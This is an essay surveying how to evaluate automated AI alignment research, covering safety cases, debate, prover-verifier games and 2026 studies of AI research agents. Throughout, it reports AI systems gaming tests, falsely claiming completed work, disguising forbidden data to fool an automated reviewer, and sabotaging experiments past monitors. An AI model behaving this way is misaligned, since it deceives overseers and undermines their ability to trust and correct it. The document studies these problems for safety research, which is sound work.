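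3. In conceptual research, they can't test the claims in time or check them formally, so they have to think and argue.

Normal science judges work by fuzzier standards than a single numerical score, but scientists have still made a lot of progress that they agree on. Carlsmith credits their ability to test ideas against new data and to check mathematics. Fields where either is harder tend to struggle. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

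Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can evaluate it, regardless of how much insight it took. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. A topic can also stop being conceptual, as when models became capable enough for researchers to run experiments on AI systems that fake good behaviour, which they had previously discussed mostly in theory.

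Carlsmith's main reason for optimism is that much alignment research is normal science, and unusually convenient to do. Researchers can run a model as often as they like, look at its internals and get results as soon as the computation finishes, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow.

He also expects companies to work on the evaluation problem for commercial reasons, because an AI that flatters its users or cheats on tests is as much of a problem in drug discovery or business strategy as in alignment. He doesn't find this fully reassuring, partly because companies might solve the problem too late, when they already have much more dangerous systems.

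His most interesting suggestion is to use automated experimental research to learn how to evaluate conceptual research. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and find out whether readers who missed them do better with AI help. For forecasting, they could train a model on data up to some past date and ask it what happened next. In each case somebody knows the right answer, so researchers can tell whether an evaluation method works.

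Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build expert-level automated researchers without relying on major conceptual advances that they can't test. But he concedes that the safety argument for a particular system is always partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

### How an assessment could mislead without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues think that combining the evidence is one of the places where automated alignment research could go badly wrong. They set aside AI researchers that scheme, and they set aside the possibility that nobody finds a solution, since people would at least know they had failed. They worry that everyone involved might be honest and still produce a convincing assessment that is wrong. Their argument has six steps:

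1. Automated alignment research aims to produce an overall safety assessment that shows a low risk of scheming and is calibrated, which means that the probabilities it gives are accurate.
2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise tasks, especially deciding what stand-in measurements reveal about alignment and combining pieces of evidence that depend on one another.
3. On these tasks, people make systematic errors that reviewers miss, and so do AI systems trained on people's judgements.
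4. The errors of AI systems will probably be harder to spot than those of human researchers.
5. In most fields later results expose such errors, but in alignment a developer could release a dangerous system first.
6. An assessment could therefore survive extensive human checking and still be catastrophically wrong.

Early on, people are expected to choose the questions and weigh the evidence while AI agents run the experiments. Later, the agents would propose whole research programmes and write the assessments, and people would be more like a funding body reading its grantees' reports. The agents would also start to design the metrics they are trying to improve, so a flaw in one metric would affect every result that used it.

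The second step is hard to dispute while nobody can safely measure alignment directly. The third has some support from history. Bowkis and colleagues mention psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify and researchers have corrected errors less well than in physics. They also report that, given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

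Those figures show that models can mislead a trusting reader, but the developers detected the behaviour well enough to count it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at the moment, but they predict that errors in harder work will go unnoticed. One experiment they propose would test this prediction by having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team look for them.

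### Why AI errors might be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the fourth step, with very different amounts of evidence behind them.

Wentworth worries that optimisation pressure from training on human approval selects for research that looks right. There is plenty of evidence that models learn to exploit flaws in automated tests, but we don't know how much the same pressure would distort judgements about what an experiment means.

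Another worry is that AI systems make alien mistakes. In a hypothetical case, an agent saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this. But a reviewer who saw the file name would spot the problem at once, and it isn't obvious that strange mistakes are harder to notice in general. The worry is stronger for mistakes that leave no visible trace. Models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might also detect a test from clues that no reviewer would think to check.

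AI researchers' mistakes may also be more correlated than human researchers' mistakes, because copies of one model share their weights and training data, while humans trained in different places and read different things. Nobody has measured how often this sharing makes agents get the same research question wrong.

The volume of research is also a problem, because more papers contain more errors and leave reviewers less time for each paper. The backlog of unformalised results among OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts is an early example.

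The last reason is that solutions for superintelligence may rest on arguments people can't follow. This is only a forecast, but the overall argument doesn't depend on it, because research that people can follow could still have the other four problems.

### Ten reassuring papers

To illustrate the problem of combining evidence, Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next AI system isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent papers would.

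They give no numbers, but some invented ones show how large the effect can be. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system schemes. Each paper reports a result that is 80% likely if the system is safe and 40% likely if it schemes. Each result then halves the odds of scheming, and if the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the odds to

0.4¹⁰ / 0.8¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

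which is a probability of about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in this case the reassuring results are 80% likely whether or not the system schemes. The odds become

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

which is a probability of about 9%. An evaluator who overlooked the shared theory would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90, even if there were no mistake in any of the papers.

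| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming with the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 9% |

With only one paper, the possibility that the shared theory is false accounts for little of the risk of scheming. After ten, it accounts for almost all the remaining risk, and another ninety papers of the same kind would barely reduce that risk. A single study of the theory itself would help far more. If it lowered the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 1%, the risk of scheming would fall to about 1%.

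Evaluators can only do this calculation for assumptions they know about. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some dependencies will be hidden and that others could appear suddenly. For example, if a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail together. An evaluator might ask an AI to pick the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a tool from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. This would make known dependencies much easier to handle, but someone would still have to identify each one before adding it to the network.

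### Yudkowsky's request for a simple principle

Yudkowsky challenged the idea that evaluators could avoid these difficulties by training an AI whose judgement is better than ours and then trusting it. He was commenting on Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), a post about delegating the problem of making advanced AI safe to AI systems. He asked how Clymer got from "humans cannot tell which alignment arguments are good or bad" to justified trust in an AI's alignment advice. He wanted a simple principle, not a large diagram in which a mistake would be hard to find.

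Yudkowsky gave the example of Open Philanthropy in 2020 wanting to train an AI that would tell it if its forecast of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless. The AI may learn only from Open Philanthropy's own writing and its judges' ratings, and the judges always rate the most reassuring essay highest. It is hard to see how the AI could learn to say that the judges are wrong. Several commenters objected that the real forecast covered a wide range of dates, but the example works for any panel that reliably prefers a mistaken view. Yudkowsky said his own institute would have the same problem.

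Yudkowsky suspected that a long paper that doesn't explain the key problem and its solution at the start is like a complicated perpetual-motion machine, whose inventor has lost track of how the conservation laws apply. A reader objected that the evidence for thermodynamics is vastly stronger than the evidence that any alignment plan must fail. Yudkowsky answered that he was asking what the plan was, not claiming that it's impossible to get good behaviour that people can't verify. His comparison therefore doesn't show that any particular plan fails.

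Clymer first proposed a deliberately concrete scheme in which developers train an AI to simulate a top researcher working for three months. Several copies of this AI create and check a simulation of six months' work, which leads to one of twelve months, and so on up to decades. He argued that because each step is small, each simulation mainly has to rule out that its successor is faking good behaviour.

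One commenter on the scheme objected that many copies working for three months can't in general replace one person thinking for six, since some work has to happen in sequence, and said that the organisation Ought had tried roughly this approach without success. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best and said he had meant it only as an illustration. Another commenter, Habryka, asked what developers would do when they caught a simulation planning to deceive them, since training it to stop might only teach it to hide the plan.

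A reply to Habryka suggested using the detector to choose between training methods but never training models against it. Suppose 20 of 100 methods produce honest models and 80 produce schemers, and the detector flags 80% of the schemers and 5% of the honest models. Of the 35 models that pass, 19 are honest, so the share of honest models rises from 20% to 54%. If developers instead trained every model until the detector stopped flagging it, all 100 might pass, leaving the share at 20%. The advantage shrinks if developers keep adjusting their methods in response to the detector, because they are then slowly optimising against it too.

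Clymer then said he actually expected developers to train AI systems mostly on tasks with known answers and add some training on harder-to-judge work at the end. A commenter summarised this as training on tasks that are easy to verify and hoping the performance carries over to one that isn't. That task is checking whether the next generation of AI will lead to a good outcome, and the commenter asked why anyone should expect the performance to carry over to it.

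Clymer called the summary roughly right but thought the disagreement was mostly about the last stage of training. He agreed that an AI trained to repeat people's current opinions about alignment would be of little use. He wanted to train it instead to imitate how people improve their opinions. Developers would then study whether it changes its mind in response to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do. If it does, and if it isn't seriously misaligned or likely to become so, he would expect its conclusions to be about as good as those people would reach with much more time.

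This is a short principle of the kind Yudkowsky had asked for. Its most important premise is that people can judge how someone reasons better than they can judge the conclusion. This is often true, as when a teacher can see that a student is weighing evidence sensibly about a question the teacher hasn't settled. But Open Philanthropy's imaginary judges might also consider an essay unreasonable because it pushed opinion in what they saw as the wrong direction. Developers could test the premise on questions whose answers they know and the judges don't, by checking whether the AI systems the judges rate as most reasonable also reach the right answers.

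Other commenters doubted that ruling out deception would be enough. One said an AI would also have to try hard on long, confusing tasks that are difficult to check, and that ordinary tests might not establish whether it does. Another imagined a musician who is sincerely kind and well-behaved but makes terrible decisions when put in charge of the economy, for lack of a skill the job requires. Clymer replied that developers have to show separately that their systems are as skilled as top experts. Clymer also said the systems would be following instructions and wouldn't have to settle new moral questions when the stakes were high. The commenter objected that systems that make nearly all the decisions about their successors will have to use judgement whatever their instructions.

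### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Two studies from 2026 gave AI agents real research to do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They chose work that Anthropic and other developers can already score.

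For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and was scored on three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark score was based on how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed, so going from 60% to 80% counted as closing half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if the method makes no improvement on just one of the benchmarks. They disqualified methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one benchmark hidden to see whether the improvements carried over to it.

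The agents improved the scores for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to the hidden benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases, the gains also appeared in conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which is consistent with Goodhart's law.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, after working on each idea for up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

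Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see their scores and try again while the people couldn't. The winning AI method was also the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top method would score about 8 points above its true value. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the agents had little to beat. A fairer test would let people see their scores and revise their ideas.

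In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. People had still done much of the hard-to-supervise work in advance by deciding which failures matter and which benchmarks measure them. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that the agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

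The study provides some evidence about two of the claims Bowkis and colleagues make. The first is that AI research will be highly correlated. For flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and for power seeking, 95% used the same general approach. The agents had read the same literature survey and could copy one another, so the similarity isn't purely an effect of sharing a model, and agents that use similar methods may not make similar errors. Still, an evaluator shouldn't count five such agents as five independent researchers.

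AI systems also learn to exploit the way people judge them. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, while some disguised forbidden training data so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the winning methods reported in the study came from cheating. The researchers could define cheating clearly because they had written the rules of a scored contest. Cheating would be harder to define in an essay on whether a safety case is adequate.

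In an early trial closer to the plan in which each AI helps align the next, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on automated audits of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on those same audits, and the audits covered only failures that people already knew how to look for.

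### Two research questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the kind of data given to a model for analysing tables has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI, further credit for experiments, and internet access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

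The graders rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, and the graders found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own. The agents went wrong in interpreting the results. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had tried to build could not exist, which its grader called a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

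AI reviewers also assessed the agents' drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their budget for running the AI unspent. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

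Kirgis and colleagues list five causes of failure: poor judgement of what makes research publishable, a lack of creative responses to problems, unwillingness to abandon a failing approach, poor use of time and money, and a tendency to forget instructions. They repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same problems, though this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

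The study is small, and its graders were coauthors who knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the questions. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Their median estimate was 30%, so failure was the expected result. The agents also had no option to report that they had failed to answer the question, which may have encouraged one of them to write the paper claiming that no answer existed. The team plans to repeat the experiment with stronger models, and the result could change quickly.

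Opus 4.8 thus succeeded in one study and failed in the other. The studies differed in too many ways for anyone to be sure why, but the lack of a score in the study by Kirgis and colleagues is a plausible explanation. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a bad idea got a low score within about half an hour and the agent could move on. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent whose experiment failed had to judge whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small, and it usually concluded that the idea was wrong. Much conceptual alignment research requires that kind of judgement and offers even less feedback.

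Bowkis and colleagues mainly fear research that convinces experts but is wrong. These failures were different, because the two papers convinced neither grader. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results in the final papers. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, which made them much better judges than most reviewers would be. If an AI proposes a new way to align a superintelligence, there may be no reviewer who has already spent months on the same questions.

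AI reviewers might fill part of the gap, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that could reliably recognise good research could also be used to train better researchers. Their results can't show whether such a reviewer exists yet, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well as one with excellent judgement. To tell them apart, someone would have to mix in papers that experts consider good and see which ones the AI accepts.

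## Making proposals easier to check

Unlike most reviewers, a proposal's author has spent months on the question it tries to answer, and usually knows which assumption is the shakiest and what result would show that the plan had failed. Including both in the proposal saves every reader the work of finding them out.

### What authors can do

Suppose a proposal contains the sentence "Our monitoring scheme makes it very unlikely that an AI research assistant will undermine alignment work." A critic can't do much with this, because "undermine" could mean almost anything and there is no way to tell what would count as failure. A more useful version might be:

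> We use "sabotage" to mean deliberately changing an experiment so that its result misleads people. For example, the assistant might delete the failed runs from a test of its successor. A second model, the monitor, reads everything the assistant does and reverses any sabotage it finds. The monitor found 190 of the 200 acts of sabotage that our staff planted. We assume that the assistant can't hide sabotage better than our staff can. We would give up the plan if we told the assistant to get sabotage past the monitor and it succeeded with more than 20 acts out of 200.

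This version is longer and less impressive, but it defines its main term, gives an example and a result, states an assumption, and describes a test that could refute it. A critic can object that careless mistakes don't count as sabotage under this definition, or run the test.

The assumption about hiding sabotage is a load-bearing premise, since the plan fails without it. Authors often reveal such premises only when challenged. Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises* recommends that an author who answers "X will go wrong" with "X will be fine because of Y and Z" highlight Y and Z as important propositions that may need their own debate. It also advises keeping the multiple-stage fallacy in mind when reading such a list, because the claim that the plan will fail has load-bearing premises too. In the example, a critic who expects the assistant to corrupt experiments assumes both that it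 would try and that the monitor would miss it.

Authors don't have to defend premises their readers already accept. Elizabeth Van Nostrand admires a paragraph by the historian Bret Devereaux on the helots, whom the Spartans enslaved. Devereaux reports that Spartans could kill helots without legal or religious consequences, cites ancient sources, compares this with the law in Athens and Rome, and concludes that Sparta was unusually brutal even for its time. A reader can challenge the facts, the comparison or the conclusion separately. Devereaux doesn't argue that slavery is wrong, because his readers already agree. An alignment proposal written for alignment researchers could likewise leave out arguments for premises they accept, but one written for officials would have to argue for some of them.

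Authors who write clearly get more criticism, which Van Nostrand calls a tax on legibility. She is much more likely to walk away from a vague argument than a clear one, because to answer the vague one she would have to imagine every reason the author might have and respond to them all. If an evaluator compares proposals by counting their known flaws, authors will learn to be vague. Funders could remove some of this incentive by refusing to consider any proposal that doesn't list its premises.

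She also thinks that demanding precision too early can kill a good idea. As a compromise, she would let authors declare an idea too young for sharp criticism, but they then couldn't ask people to do much based on it. This would suit alignment well, because a half-formed idea might deserve a few weeks of someone's time, but nobody should release a system because of it.

People can also fake legibility. Van Nostrand describes advertisements for alternative medicine that begin with exact, well-referenced numbers of neurons and neurotransmitters, then imply that a pill works on them without explaining how. An alignment proposal could similarly follow ten pages of careful definitions with a vague sentence about why any of it makes an AI safe. Critics should therefore check whether the conclusion depends on the precise parts.

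### What rewriting did for infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism has a difficult original presentation and a later one for newcomers. In their mathematical posts of 2020, Appel and Kosoy built the theory from pairs, each made up of a number and a signed measure, which is like a probability distribution but can take negative values. They defined their main object as a set of these pairs that meets a list of conditions. Specialists need such definitions to check the theorems. Other readers asked for a one-page introduction, because few people will start on 12,000 words of heavy mathematics without knowing what it is meant to achieve.

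*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* starts instead with coin flips. Someone who has seen h heads in n flips, and assumes only that the coin has some fixed bias, can estimate the chance of heads on the next flip as

(h + 1) / (n + 2).

This works well if the assumption is true. Suppose instead that the flips come in blocks that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. The first seven flips include 5 heads, so the formula gives heads a 6/9 chance, or 67%, just before a run of eight tails. After that run it gives tails a 65% chance, and the next sixteen flips are heads. The estimate never settles on a value, which a reader can confirm by hand.

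Next comes a bet. Bob faces two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask him. Bob can refuse to bet, but if he bets he gains 1.1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. At even odds the bet seems to be worth 0.05. But Omega knows what Bob would say to each question and asks one he will get wrong if it can. Bob is safe only if he would be right about both, which has a 1/4 chance, so the bet is really worth

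¼ × 1.1 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, goes by the worst case and refuses, as in Kosoy's example of the even-numbered digits.

Readers can now criticise the theory without learning its mathematics. If Omega were choosing at random, Ingrid would get 0.05 less every round by being cautious, so someone might ask how often the world is really that hostile. The exposition also argues that an agent can't hold a hypothesis more complex than itself, and treats this as an obstacle to learning. One reader replied that an agent can sometimes identify a process it couldn't simulate. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is connected, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But the agent can tell which size the function returns by submitting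 a network of n points that are all connected to each other, because the answer will be n in the first case and 1 in the second.

The reply conceded the example but called it contrived. In practice, people would need to write down a set of hypotheses that an agent could feasibly learn from and that included an exact description of the universe. The reply considered this extremely implausible. Whether or not it is right, an outsider and a supporter of the theory could now disagree about one specific premise.

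Parts of the theory are still hard to follow after the rewriting. The introduction leaves out the more general objects that the theory needs for updating on evidence, and later posts in the series still have separate sections of proofs. Someone who has followed the bet can say what problem the theory addresses, but not whether its theorems are true or whether an AI could be built on it. Simplification is dangerous if a reader forgets this and approves the theory because the introduction made sense.

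### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have a standard way to set out an argument for checking, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a stricter kind of assurance case. They thought existing cases had worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems based on machine learning. They wanted a case to explain in ordinary language why the system has the properties claimed for it, with a conclusion that follows deductively from the premises wherever possible. They also wanted the people writing the case to search systematically for doubts and record how they answered each one.

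*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the parts of an assurance case. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "The train is safe", and evidence establishes facts relevant to a claim. An argument is the rule that leads from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim, and a side claim is an extra assumption the argument needs. A defeater is a doubt about any of these.

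The monitoring proposal could have the following safety case. Suppose the assistant will carry out 50,000 tasks in its first six months.

| Part | Content | A doubt to record |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The chance that sabotage goes uncorrected in six months is at most 1% | Ignores other harms, such as the assistant copying itself elsewhere |
| Claim 1 | The chance that the assistant ever attempts sabotage is at most 10% | Needs evidence about 50,000 tasks |
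| Evidence 1 | It attempted none in 2,000 test tasks | It may have recognised the tests |
| Claim 2 | If it attempts sabotage, the monitor misses at most 10% of attempts | It may learn what the monitor misses |
| Evidence 2 | The monitor found 190 of 200 planted acts | The assistant may hide sabotage better than staff do |
| Argument | 10% × 10% = 1% | The assistant may try more than once |
| Side claim | The monitor reads everything the assistant does | Some tools may keep no record |

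Claim 1 is poorly supported even if the assistant never recognised a test. An assistant that sabotages one task in 1,000 would have about a 14% chance of completing 2,000 tests without attempting sabotage, and would then attempt it about 50 times in 50,000 real tasks. The developers would need well over a million tests with no sabotage attempts to support Claim 1 by testing alone.

The argument is also flawed because the assistant can attempt sabotage more than once. If the monitor misses 5% of attempts and the assistant makes 50, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The developers could fix this by permanently withdrawing the assistant the first time the monitor catches it. Sabotage would then go uncorrected only if the monitor missed the first attempt, which has a 5% chance. But without Claim 1, the case can show only that the risk is at most the 10% allowed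 by Claim 2, which is ten times the risk in the main claim.

A critic could work all this out without knowing how either model works. The developers can also see from the layout that their next step is to improve the monitor or accept a higher risk.

The doubt about how well the assistant hides sabotage is harder to remove. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a similar doubt about the evidence that monitoring detects every new kind of cyber attack within a day. The developers must refute the doubt, reduce the problem, or record it as a residual risk that people have to accept to deploy the system. The method doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how much evidence is enough, so the developers have to decide.

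### Safety cases for training

A system can do harm before anyone deploys it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

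The guidelines include a way to look for defeaters. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, another team member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run, and auditors get enough access to verify the case. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

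This makes disagreement somebody's job, which should help with the shortage of critics. But the dissenter and the reviewers all work for the company, and may share its assumptions and its interest in continuing.

Outsiders have begun to examine some of OpenAI's claims. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement under which six people from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will spend four months assessing four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions:

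1. Training didn't encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests don't provoke it.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are much easier to challenge than "our models are aligned". A single confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the third claim. Listing the claims also shows that the fourth should be examined first, because if it is false, seeing no subversion in tests or internal use is weak evidence that there was none.

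How well outsiders can check the claims depends on what they can see. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that the outside assessors had very narrow access and couldn't read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Apollo will be able to explain in its reports how redactions limit its conclusions, which would at least let readers see where evidence is missing.

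### When a safety case gives false confidence

A neat structure can make weak evidence look strong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the case as paperwork and left about 40% of the hazards open.

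The monitoring case could mislead in the same way. There was almost no evidence for the first 10%, but a manager who saw only "10% × 10% = 1%" might think somebody had measured the risk. A vague assurance would have been less likely to give that impression.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that Haddon-Cave found the faults by examining the document, and that careful readers could have found them earlier. This is a good reason to hire hostile readers, but a safety case can record only the doubts somebody has thought of. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, raises this worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which rely on listing the risks. He thinks following all the guidelines would be a great improvement, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

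### Debate

Human critics may be too few, or not skilled enough, to raise the doubts that matter about a very complex proposal. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested in 2018 that AI systems could raise them for us. In their method, called debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge picks. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

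The judge may not have to check the whole argument. Suppose one AI gives a false total for a column of a million figures. Its opponent disputes the total, so the first AI has to state a total for each half of the column. If the two halves add up to the false total, at least one of them must be wrong, and the opponent disputes that one. The first AI then has to give totals for the two parts of that half, and so on. Within 20 rounds they are arguing about a single figure, which the judge can look up. If the original total had been right, the first AI could have defended every part of it.

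In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can settle. A judge who reads one AI's proof can handle problems in the class NP. With ideal debaters, the same judge could handle PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In an early experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

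But the opponent has to know which half of the column is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem that arises when it doesn't, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. They had noticed in debates between people about physics questions that a dishonest debater could produce a long argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, but neither could find it.

For example, suppose an AI debater claims that an enormous number has no prime factors below its square root. It splits the range into a million parts and claims that each part contains no prime factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of these claims is false, but neither AI may have time to find it. An opponent who picks a part at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the false claim. The judge can't side with an opponent who only insists that there must be a mistake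 somewhere, because an honest debater with a long argument would then lose too.

In this example the opponent could instead win by using a quick test that shows a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A critic of a long argument that some future AI is safe may have no such shortcut.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a partial solution in 2025. The prover breaks its claim into parts, and the estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then has to pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. For the enormous number, the estimator can give each part a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of containing no factor. The prover can't show that any of these estimates is wrong unless it knows where the factor is. But across a million parts, the estimates imply that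 on average one part contains a factor, so they don't support the prover's claim, and the estimator no longer has to find the mistake.

An honest debater can provably win under this protocol without much more computation than its opponent, provided that the argument is stable. An argument is stable, roughly, if small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. An argument in which a million steps must all hold is very unstable, so a true claim might fail if it can only be supported that way. Nobody knows whether the arguments we need about advanced AI can be made stable.

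### Experiments with human judges

Experiments on debate have mostly used questions about long texts that the judges couldn't read in full. In an early experiment in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people who knew the text write one argument for a correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments didn't make judges more accurate, though reading passages that a person had selected from the text did.

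Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 by letting human debaters answer each other over several rounds and quote from the text. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which supports the hope that persuasiveness helps honest debaters more than dishonest ones.

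In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues ran an experiment on topics about which the judges already had strong opinions. They asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about covid to judge factual claims with help from either two debating AI systems or a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall compared with the single adviser, and by about 15% for people with mainstream views and 5% for sceptics.

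These results are encouraging, but the judges mostly lacked information rather than ability. Once a debater quoted the right passage, an ordinary reader could see why it mattered. An official judging a proposal for a superintelligence might have all the relevant passages and still not understand them. The experiments also used fairly short arguments, so they provide little evidence about obfuscated ones.

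### Training a model to be checkable

Developers could also train an AI to write arguments that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with primary-school mathematics problems, using a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions for a much smaller model, the verifier, to check. The prover earned a reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

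As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier for people to judge accurately under a time limit. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers called this difference a legibility tax. The tradeoff might often be worthwhile in alignment, since a brilliant proposal that nobody can assess may be less useful than a slightly worse one that people can. But a developer in a race would be tempted to put performance ahead of checkability.

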